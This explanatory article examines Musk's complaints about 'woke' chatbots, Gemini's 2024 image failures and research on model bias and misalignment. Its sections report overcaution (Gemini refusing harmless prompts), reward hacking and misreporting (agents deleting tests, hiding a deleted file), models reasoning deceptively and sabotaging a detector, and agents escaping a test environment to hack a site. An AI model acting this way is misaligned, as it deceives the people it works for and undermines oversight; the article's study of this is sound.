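# Elon Musk's campaign against "woke AI" and Google Gemini's image generation

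## What did Musk object to in ChatGPT and Gemini?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and he left its board in 2018. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and became part of SpaceX in 2026. Since December 2022 Musk has said that OpenAI, Google and other companies train their chatbots to be "woke". He uses the word as a pejorative for progressive views on race, sex and gender, and he calls the spread of those views through institutions the "woke mind virus". His accusation drew the most attention in February 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms.

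A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The company then trains the model further to shape how it behaves, which is called fine-tuning. It also gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, which come before anything the user types (the prompt). Musk's complaints are mostly about fine-tuning and system prompts, because a company's staff use them to set what the model should answer and what it should decline.

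### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next month, a user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "turn off the woke settings for GPT", according to Vice's *‘Just Another Hype Cycle’*. Musk replied on 16 December: "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’* (Prakash, 2023) instead describes the post as a reply to Altman's complaint about users who coaxed racist and sexist answers out of ChatGPT and then took offence. In both accounts, Musk was objecting to the filters on the model's answers.

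Other critics were collecting examples of those filters at work. ChatGPT declined to tell a joke about women. *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’* (Daniel, 2023) reported that the chatbot also declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump, on the ground that it gave only neutral answers, but wrote one for Joe Biden. Musk's post conflated uneven treatment with lying. The poem responses are fair evidence of uneven treatment but weaker evidence of lying, because a chatbot that declines to write a poem withholds something without asserting anything false.

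The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* quotes a February 2023 post by a journalist at the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* about ChatGPT's answer to a moral dilemma. The dilemma was whether someone should utter a racial slur, where nobody would hear it, to stop a bomb from killing people. In some versions the bomb was nuclear and would kill millions. ChatGPT said no, because using a slur is never morally permissible. Musk replied only, "Concerning." Very few moral theories would support ChatGPT's answer. Most likely, OpenAI had trained the model hard against slurs and hardly at all on cases where refusing to use one would lead to something much worse.

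Musk was by then recruiting for a lab of his own. Igor Babuschkin, a researcher he had hired away from Google's DeepMind, told the news site The Information that the goal was better reasoning and "factualness", not fewer safeguards. Musk posted memes in which "Based AI" scares off "Woke AI" ("based" is right-wing slang for the opposite of woke). In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI". xAI, the company behind the plan, was founded that March and released Grok in November, according to Forbes' *Google Stops Gemini AI From Making Images Of People* (2024). So when Gemini failed three months later, Musk was commenting on a direct competitor.

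### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot, Bard, at the start of February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. By 20 February users were posting complaints on X. The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) describes a post by a former Google employee, who wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist" and shared results for requests such as "a Swedish woman" that appeared to show mostly or entirely women of colour. Other users asked for popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. Google conceded on 21 February that the feature was "missing the mark". It stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people on 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*) and gave an explanation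 the next day.

The failure began with an attempt to correct a real fault in image generators. They learn from captioned pictures and tend to answer a vague request with the most typical match, which is often a stereotype. The *Washington Post* found in 2023 that Stable Diffusion XL, a popular generator, drew only white people for "a productive person" and only people of colour for "a person at social services". Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" twenty times and got twenty young men who all appeared to be white. Google also had its own reasons to worry, because in 2015 its Photos app had labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. The company spent years afterwards building teams to prevent anything similar.

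Changing a user's prompt is faster and cheaper than fixing the training pictures. In July 2022 OpenAI began adding words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to some users' prompts without showing them. Later systems used a language model to rewrite the prompt. Baum and Villasenor observed this in DALL-E 3, which expands every short prompt into a long one before drawing. "Generate a banana" became several sentences about a ripe banana on a white background, and "a group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. DALL-E 3 added "diverse" when the prompt contained "a group of", but not when it was just "rich people". Even with the added word, slightly fewer than half of twenty pictures showed any mix of skin tones.

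The method does work on its intended problem. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, tested it on three image models and found a significant increase in diversity. Peinl defines bias as an unfair deviation from population statistics when the prompt is neutral, but Gemini went wrong on prompts that were not neutral. Unlike "a person walking a dog", the prompt "a German soldier in 1943" specifies the population.

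In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account and named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly classed them as sensitive. Raghavan did not explain how the second fault came about.

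One request ran into both problems. A New York Times report, which the Bangkok Post ran as *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, described a user who asked Gemini for an image of a German soldier in 1943. Gemini refused. That may have been the excess caution Raghavan described or a deliberate block on Nazi imagery; Google did not say. The user tried again with a typing error, "Generate an image of a 1943 German Solidier", and Gemini returned several pictures of people of colour in German uniform. Presumably the misspelling got the request past the check that had stopped the first one. The tuning for a range of people then applied as it would have to the dog walker, even though the year and nationality should have switched it off.

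The Associated Press could not verify the prompts behind the most famous pictures, but there is little reason to doubt that Gemini produced such images. A colleague of The Verge's reporter got the same kind of soldier from Gemini's mobile app. The reporter's own request for "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. A request for "the Founding Fathers" in the same test produced almost entirely white men, so either the fault was inconsistent or Google was already fixing it.

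The refusals are harder to explain as a missing exception for history. Gemini generated a Chinese couple or a Black couple on request, but responded to requests for a white couple with a message that it could not generate people "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", so as to avoid harmful stereotypes. That reason would rule out all three couples. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, and gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that should have worked. Gemini's over-caution did extend well beyond race. In tests for the Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, it also declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square. But the unequal treatment of the couples is the best evidence Musk's side had, and Google's explanation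 barely addresses it.

### What Google confirmed about hidden prompts

Many people came to believe that Gemini had secretly rewritten their prompts. In its explanation, Google confirmed "tuning" and said that the feature ran on an image model called Imagen 2, but did not mention rewriting.

The idea that Gemini rewrote prompts came largely from users who questioned it about itself. In one exchange about a picture of a leprechaun, Gemini answered that it had added words like "diverse" or "inclusive" and specified ethnicities and genders, according to The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think The Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any Worse*. That answer alone is poor evidence, since chatbots often make up plausible accounts of how they work. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) is more confident in its headline than in its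 text, which says only that Gemini "seems to" add such terms. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* treats the rewriting as fact without citing a confirmation from Google.

Gemini probably rewrote users' prompts before passing them to the image model. OpenAI and Meta had used similar techniques, and rewriting would explain the pictures, because an image model that receives "a South Asian soldier in German uniform, 1943" will draw that. If Gemini did rewrite prompts, the fault lay in an instruction that Google's staff could edit, not in the image model.

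### Musk's posts about Google

Musk joined in on the evening of 21 February with a cartoon of two paths for AI, one marked "Maximum truth-seeking" beside the xAI logo and the other "Woke Racist" beside the OpenAI and Gemini logos. On 22 February he wrote that "the woke mind virus is killing Western Civilization" and extended the charge to Google's search results, Facebook, Instagram and Wikipedia. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Escalates His War With Google After Latest AI Accusations* quotes the post. On 23 February he said he was glad that Google had overplayed its hand, because the pictures had made its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming" clear to everyone. ITC.ua's *Elon Musk accuses Google of insane racist anti-civilization programming* (2024) reproduces that post. The pictures were not evidence about Google Search, which Raghavan described as a separate system.

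Musk also attacked Google staff by name. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, had written on 21 February that Google designed its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and that historical contexts "have more nuance to them". Critics dug up his old political posts. Musk called him a "nut" and "a big part of why Google's AI is so racist and sexist" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*). Krawczyk had made his X account private the day before.

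Musk says a senior Google executive called him twice. On 23 February he wrote that the executive had talked to him for an hour the previous night and promised "immediate action to fix the racial and gender bias in Gemini". The post appears in SlashGear's *Is Elon Musk Really Going To Build His Own Search Engine*. Two days later he wrote that the executive had called again and now expected the fix to take a few months. Musk said he replied that he doubted "Google's woke bureaucratic blob" would allow it. He added that unless the people responsible left the company, nothing would change "except to make the bias less obvious and more pernicious". Musk did not name the executive, and his posts are the only evidence for the calls.

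### The Jenner question

By then the argument had moved from Gemini's pictures to its written answers, which users were also posting. One put Musk's influence on society on a level with Adolf Hitler's. On 25 February, Musk took up an answer about Caitlyn Jenner, the former Olympic decathlete, who is a transgender woman. A user had asked whether one should misgender Jenner, by referring to her as a man, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini's reply began with an unqualified no. It then called the question "a complex one" with "no easy answer" and set out considerations on each side, according to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner*. Musk called this "extremely alarming", given that Gemini would be at the heart of every Google product. Jenner posted that she would definitely prefer to be misgendered, and Musk applauded her, DT Next reported.

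Robert Graham, a technology commentator, asked Grok the same question. It also answered no, whether "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason", without Gemini's qualifications. Daily Dot (2024) found that other users got milder answers from Grok that still rejected misgendering. Musk did not respond to them.

These few screenshots are limited evidence, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Still, they count against the theory that Google's bureaucracy produced the answer, since xAI had no such bureaucracy and its owner wanted the opposite. A more likely cause is something the two companies shared, such as training text from the same internet. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's anti-woke chatbot Grok is too woke for its audience* reports that when users complained in December 2023 that Grok was woke, Musk replied that the internet was "overrun with woke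 nonsense" and that Grok would improve. He did not apply this explanation to Google.

### Company ideology or a bad correction?

Musk thought Gemini reflected the beliefs of the people who made it. An unnamed former Google AI researcher agreed, telling The Free Press that "the model is just a reflection of the people who trained it," in a passage that Mind Matters (2024) reprinted. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and says he generally avoids culture-war subjects, was just as harsh about the pictures, but his first accusation against Google was timidity. A company that fears a headline about racism may build the same product as one whose staff hold the beliefs Musk objected to, so an observer cannot tell from the pictures alone which kind of company made them.

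Margaret Mitchell offered the main rival diagnosis in Time. She had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, so she too had a quarrel with the company. She argued that Google had applied the lessons of AI ethics badly. Developers, she said, should list in advance the ways people will use a system, including misuse, and decide what a good result would be for each. A request for a historical scene would obviously be on that list, but Gemini instead applied a "one size fits all" correction. Mitchell credits the team with foreseeing that the model would otherwise show too many white people, and guesses that the staff who could have foreseen the other uses lacked the power to insist on them.

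Google's leaders also described a failure of process. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff on 27 February that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable", and promised structural changes and better testing before launches, in a memo published in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (Albergotti, 2024). Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said a few days later that the image failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing", but he conceded more to Musk than Pichai had. He said that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it, and that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply enough would also find answers that seemed far left (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*).

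A bad correction explains the pictures better than Musk's diagnosis does. No progressive programme calls for depicting Nazis as Black, and a picture of Native American women in the Senate of the 1800s hides discrimination that progressives want people to remember. Such images come from applying a rule without regard to context. Musk's diagnosis better explains why nobody caught the problem. Mitchell herself observes that a pro-white bias was "an easily foreseeable PR nightmare", and Google had evidently guarded against that bias much more carefully than against the opposite one. A team with different politics might well have tested the prompt "Founding Fathers" before launch.

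Because they diagnosed the problem differently, Musk wanted the people responsible out of Google, while Mitchell wanted people with her kind of training to have more say there. Google promised better testing. Carroll reports in *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the feature "well-intended" and expected a repair within weeks. Google took six months, announcing on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would again make pictures of people, using a newer image model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English.

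## Why does Musk call political bias a danger, and does the argument hold?

In December 2022, Musk posted that woke AI was "deadly" but didn't explain how it would kill anyone. At the Viva Technology conference in Paris in May 2024, he complained that the big companies' AI programs were "pandering to political correctness" instead of seeking the truth, and he shared a clip of the remarks again that September, as Perkins (2024) reported in *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI*. He later explained how the harm would come about in two interviews with the podcaster Joe Rogan in 2025 and one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026.

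Musk makes two arguments in these interviews and tends to conflate them, though evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the first, an AI pursues a single value regardless of the consequences. In the second, an AI has to say things it does not believe and goes mad.

### An AI with one overriding goal

Musk gave Rogan an early version while they were laughing about Gemini's diverse Nazi soldiers. If a company programs an AI so that "the only acceptable outcome is a diverse outcome", he said, the AI might decide that there are too many white men in power and execute them. The passage is in PolitiQuote's *If you program an AI and say like, like the only acceptable…*, a machine transcript. He gave a fuller version on 31 October 2025, which Smart (2025) quotes in *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*. Set out in steps, it runs:

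1. A company can teach an AI to put one value above all others. Musk's examples are that "diversity is the most important thing" and that there is "nothing worse than mis-gendering".
2. AI will become too powerful for anyone to stop. Musk asks Rogan to assume that it "becomes omnipotent", and doubts that anyone will ever control a superintelligence.
3. Such an AI will do whatever best serves its top value, regardless of the cost to everything else. Musk does not state this premise, but the argument needs it.
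4. Killing people may serve that value best: "if you eliminate all humans then no-one can get mis-gendered".
5. So the AI may kill everyone, or everyone of one kind. If everybody has to be diverse, "there can be no straight white men", and the AI executes Musk and Rogan.

The conclusion about misgendering follows from the premises. An AI that ranks outcomes by the number of misgenderings, and uses the number of deaths only to break ties, would rank 8 billion deaths with no misgendering above one misgendering with no deaths. Killing everyone would keep the number of misgenderings at zero forever, because there would be no one left to misgender.

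But *m* could just as well count traffic accidents, insults or false beliefs, since an empty world has none of those either. Musk's own remedy has the same problem, because an AI whose only goal was to reduce the number of false beliefs could also do so by killing the people who hold them. The argument is about badly specified goals in general, and progressive values are one example among many. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the general point in 2003 with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

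Musk could answer that these values are the most likely example because companies actually train them into their models. Gemini's pictures partly support him, since they came from a crude rule about diversity. But his argument about diversity only works if the AI follows a rule at least that crude, because killing all the straight white men would make the population less diverse.

The bigger weakness is in the first premise. Musk's evidence shows chatbots following rigid rules, but his conclusion requires an AI that pursues a goal. A chatbot that refuses to misgender anyone is following a rule about its own words, and it would let a bomb go off rather than break that rule. That would be a terrible choice, and it is a fair reason to worry about rigid rules in a system that controls anything important. But an AI that kills everyone to prevent misgendering is pursuing a goal for the whole world,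 not just following a rule about what it says.

There is also a gap between giving an answer and acting on it. Musk told Rogan that ChatGPT and Gemini had at one point ranked misgendering Caitlyn Jenner as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. Gemini's reply was more hedged, and it concerned a hypothetical case in which Gemini could do nothing. The gap has narrowed since 2024, because companies now run the same models as agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. What a model says about a dilemma might predict what it does as an agent, and researchers who estimate the exchange rates that models apply between human lives are partly trying to find out whether it does. Nobody has shown that a model that gives Gemini's answer about Jenner would act on it.

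### An AI that has to lie

Musk made the other argument most clearly to Patel, who interviewed him jointly with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe and host of the podcast Cheeky Pint:

1. A politically correct AI "says things that it doesn't believe", or has "axioms that are incompatible".
2. Training an AI in this way can make it "go insane and do terrible things".
3. So developers should make sure that an AI says things that are "correct, not politically correct".

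His example was HAL, the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Stanley Kubrick wrote with Arthur C. Clarke. According to Musk, HAL's makers told it to take the astronauts to a monolith but keep them from learning what the monolith was. HAL, he said, "concluded that it therefore had to take them there dead." Musk thinks Clarke's message was "don't make the AI lie".

Clarke's novel gives Musk some support, because it attributes HAL's breakdown to a conflict between truth and concealment. But Musk's own summary of the plot suggests another reading, in which HAL is sane and does what its makers asked for instead of what they wanted. Delivering the astronauts dead satisfied both of its instructions, because nobody had specified that they should arrive alive. On this reading, the story illustrates the danger of badly specified goals, and an honest computer with careless orders could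 be just as deadly. The instruction that caused the problem was also an order to keep a secret, which does not necessarily require lying; companies routinely tell chatbots to keep their system prompts confidential.

A film can't settle how AI systems behave, and the first premise is also flawed because it treats two different things as lies. A picture of a Black George Washington, offered as a likeness, is false, and anyone can check it against the portraits. The judgment that misgendering is seriously wrong may be foolish or badly weighted, but there is no such record to check it against. Some philosophers hold that moral judgments can be true or false, but even on their view, a false judgment is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, and Musk offers no evidence that Gemini did. Grok's similar answer suggests that Gemini picked up the attitude from internet text, in which case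 it was repeating what it had learned.

The argument does apply to politically awkward facts. If a company trained its model to misstate a crime statistic or a medical finding because the truth embarrassed the company's political side, the model would produce false statements that contradicted its other training. Musk's complaint would then be right whichever side the company was on.

### Is truth-seeking a safeguard?

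Musk's remedy is to build an AI whose goal is to understand the universe. Patel pressed him on whether this would make an AI safe. Physicists under the Nazis and the Soviets discovered new physics, Patel said, so a person can be rigorous about nature and still serve a terrible cause. He said truth-seeking in physics "doesn't seem like a universally alignment-inducing behavior".

Musk replied that someone stuck in a system need not believe in it. He cited Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer, who he said was put on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. Patel pointed out that von Braun then helped the regime, and called the physicist Werner Heisenberg an enthusiastic Nazi. Both men were imprecise about the history. The Gestapo arrested von Braun in 1944 but released him after about two weeks, and Heisenberg never joined the Nazi party. But Musk's reply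 concedes the point, because von Braun's rockets killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp whether or not he believed in the cause.

Patel also asked why an AI that wanted to understand the universe would care about people. He noted that humans try to understand the universe but do not spread chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees, and that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that people might be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk said that killing humanity would free up material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and would lose the information that humanity holds.

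That answer works only if the alternatives are rocks and identical robots. As Patel said, an AI could build a million different kinds of robot. It could also satisfy its curiosity about people by experimenting on them or keeping a few under observation. Musk was modest about his proposal. He called the outcomes "only probabilities", said trying was better than not trying, and did not expect humans to control something far more intelligent than they are.

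The objection most relevant to political bias came from Patel, who argued that cheating in training is a more general problem than politics, because most of the computing power in training goes into solving problems. Much of the training of current models uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program called a verifier scores the result, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Instead of solving the problem, a model can raise its score by fooling the verifier, for example by deleting a test that its code would have failed. Researchers call this reward hacking. Patel imagined a future AI that designs a SpaceX engine too complicated for people to check and earns its reward by falsely claiming that the design is right.

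Musk said that "reality is the best verifier" because nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that an AI could respect physics and still fool the people who read its reports. Musk said that humans already fool each other all the time, which is true but doesn't answer Patel's objection. A test firing can show that an engine runs that day, but not whether the AI hid a fault that will appear on the hundredth flight.

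Musk gave a better answer when Patel asked how xAI would solve the problem. He wanted "debuggers" that trace a model's mistake or deception back through its internal workings to the stage of training that caused it, and he praised Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, for its work on this. Such tools would catch a lie about an engine as readily as a lie about politics. They would also test Musk's assumption that a model doesn't believe the politically correct answers it gives.

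### Experiments on bad training that spreads

Musk's claim that a little bad training can make an AI do terrible things sounds less far-fetched now than it did in 2022. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then sometimes included malicious advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

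Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 with more realistic training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and at the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses. When they asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model went on cheating.

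Both studies support Musk's warning in general terms. Narrow training can change how a model behaves in general, and the effect depends on whether the model learns the behaviour as deceit or as something its users want. But neither study trained a model on anything political, so neither shows that training on diversity would have the same effect as training on cheating.

The closest test of Musk's concern about AI saying what it doesn't believe came in November 2026. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. When the question was where to see the Eiffel Tower, Madrid was a mild error and the Gulf of Mexico an extreme one. None of the content was harmful, but the more strongly the original model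 disbelieved the answers, the worse it behaved on unrelated questions after training. With wrong mathematics answers, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The trained models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still favoured the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

The researchers then changed one fact at a time, for 12 facts about current events. They estimated what the model believed with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to score how true the model takes a statement to be. The more the model still believed the true fact after training, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. In a second version, the training data presented a coherent story in which the false fact was true. The model then tended to believe the falsehood,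 and for 11 of the 12 facts it became less misaligned than a model that had only learned to assert it.

This is the best evidence for Musk's argument about lying, better than anything he has cited. But it also limits the argument, because the danger in this experiment came from the mismatch between what the model said and what it believed. A model that sincerely held progressive views would not be at risk in this way, and training a model to deny what it believed would carry the same risk whether the aim was to sound more woke or less. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used only false facts, and they note that training a model to withhold information may work differently, so the result may not apply to the many complaints about ChatGPT and Gemini that concerned refusals.

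Another experiment did test political slant. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat wrote left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose and without factual errors, then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set. The left-trained model moved left on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the right-trained model moved right by a similar amount. Some of the models' answers were extreme. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model wrote that "nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains". A right-trained version attributed most of the gap between Black and white IQ scores to genes.

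One dataset from Graham and colleagues is close to what Musk has in mind: 50 answers to workplace questions in the style of a human-resources consultant with a focus on diversity. Training on them moved GPT-4.1 left across unrelated topics, about 90% as far as the left-wing economics answers had, and the model endorsed disruptive "direct action" against fascists. So Musk is right that a slant in one area can spread to others. But Graham and colleagues found the same effect in both political directions, and their models changed in opinion without starting to scheme or sabotage code. The effect was also smaller when they mixed in ordinary training data, and when they used a Google model, Gemma 3, in place of GPT-4.1. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 suggest that xAI has the same reason to worry as its competitors.

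The percentages in these studies cannot be directly compared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a measured rate depends on the training data, the model, the judge that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Damage to a model's general abilities can also look like malice. An answer that praises violence and an attempt to sabotage a safety tool may both count as misaligned, but only the sabotage attempt resembles what Musk fears.

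### How often AI agents cheat

Reward hacking has already caused trouble that had nothing to do with politics. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents trying to get a high score on a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

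The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

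OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Of the models it names, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%, although Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon.

These figures are relevant to honesty because an agent that games its score or hides the damage it did is deceiving the person who gave it the task. They are awkward for Musk, who presents Grok as the truth-seeking alternative, because Grok cheated in half of its runs despite whatever xAI has done to keep it from being politically correct. If political correctness were a main cause of deception, OpenAI's models should have done worse than Grok, but they did far better.

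They have almost nothing to do with politics, though. Deleting a colleague's file is neither left-wing nor right-wing, and Gray Swan treats bias as a separate risk. The models also differ in size, age and training, so Grok's score is no evidence that Musk's politics made it cheat. Two Google models scored more than 50 points apart, which suggests that the details of training matter much more here than a company's ideology.

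## Do AI models have the biases Musk describes?

Musk makes two claims about bias that need separate evidence. He says chatbots' answers lean left, and in his story of an AI that executes straight white men, he assumes a model can value some people's lives less than others'. Most models do lean left when researchers question them about politics. The results on how models value lives are more shocking, but they depend much more on how researchers ask.

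### Putting a number on a life

A chatbot may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's but still favour one group when it has to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested for such preferences by making models choose between two outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and answer only "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes pick "A" whatever it stands for.

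The researchers then turned the choices into numbers called utilities. If a model picks one outcome almost every time, that outcome gets a much higher utility than the other, and if it picks each half the time, the two utilities are equal. For each group of people, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of lives:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, *b* is the utility of saving one life, and *a* sets how fast utility rises as *N* grows. The exchange rate between two groups comes from the numbers of lives at which their utilities are equal.

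Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.5 for two countries, and that *b* is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Saving one person in the first country has a utility of 1.5. Saving *N* people in the second has the same utility when 0.5 ln *N* equals 1, which makes *N* about 7.4. The model therefore values 7.4 lives in the second country the same as one in the first. If *a* were 0.25 for both countries, the same gap in *b* would give an exchange rate of about 55. So a huge exchange rate can mean that a model strongly favours one group, or just that the number of people saved has little effect on the utilities.

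Using this method, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, roughly 20 American lives for one Nigerian life, and about 10 Christian lives for one atheist life.

In October 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium, used a similar method on newer models, having them choose whom to save from terminal illness. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, a white life was worth an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. In GPT-5's, the non-white groups were worth almost the same, and a white life was worth a twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, gave nearly the same result as GPT-5. The gap between the sexes was smaller. A man's life was worth about two thirds of a woman's in Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and less than a quarter in GPT-5 Mini's.

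Grok 4 Fast was the only model whose results were roughly equal by both race and sex. Arctotherium believes that xAI did this deliberately, because the result matches Musk's stated views. xAI had not explained the result.

### Do the exchange rates mean what they seem to?

These numbers would support Musk's fear better than anything in Gemini's pictures, except that the rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before they choose, as Mazeika reported in an online discussion of the research. An AI that made life-and-death decisions would probably reason first, although a developer in a hurry might turn reasoning off.

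The names used for the groups also affect the results. In Arctotherium's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" at the top of the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. Both phrases refer to the same people, so a consistent valuation of their lives would have ranked them about the same. The difference more likely comes from the tone of the text in which each phrase usually appears. The same effect may have lowered the score for "white", since a lot of writing that singles out white people as a group is critical of them.

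In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much trivial changes in format affect models' stated values. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys. The researchers also found that the main results of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when models had the option to express indifference.

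Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They found that GPT-4o's preferences stayed similar across seven languages and several changes of phrasing, and they counted a model that always picked "A" as indifferent. But they measured that similarity by correlating utilities across outcomes as different as an asteroid impact and the gift of a kayak. Those correlations could stay high even if the much smaller differences between nationalities changed.

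The bias does not always run in the direction Musk fears. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues applied the exchange-rate method to Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, and found that it valued white lives well above those of every other racial group. The forced choices do reveal a real bias, because an unbiased model's exchange rates should be near 1 however quickly it answers, but they are poor evidence of what a model would do if lives depended on it.

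The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, has since applied forced choices to other subjects in its *AI Values Dashboard*, launched in 2026. Researchers ask models to choose between two prominent people, companies or countries, such as which person they trust more to do the right thing or which country should gain influence. The model gives a brief reason and a choice, with its longer reasoning turned off. A formula like the one for chess ratings turns the choices into scores. A lead of 400 points means the model picks the higher-ranked name about ten times out of eleven.

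The dashboard measures favour and trust, not how models value lives, so it can't confirm or refute the older results. Its scores also need a different standard, because there is nothing wrong with trusting one politician more than another, but it's hard to defend valuing the lives of one race more than those of another.

### Do the answers lean left?

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six AI models. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, the newspaper used questions researchers had designed and asked for 30-word answers. A reporter judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both. The model versions below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

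| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
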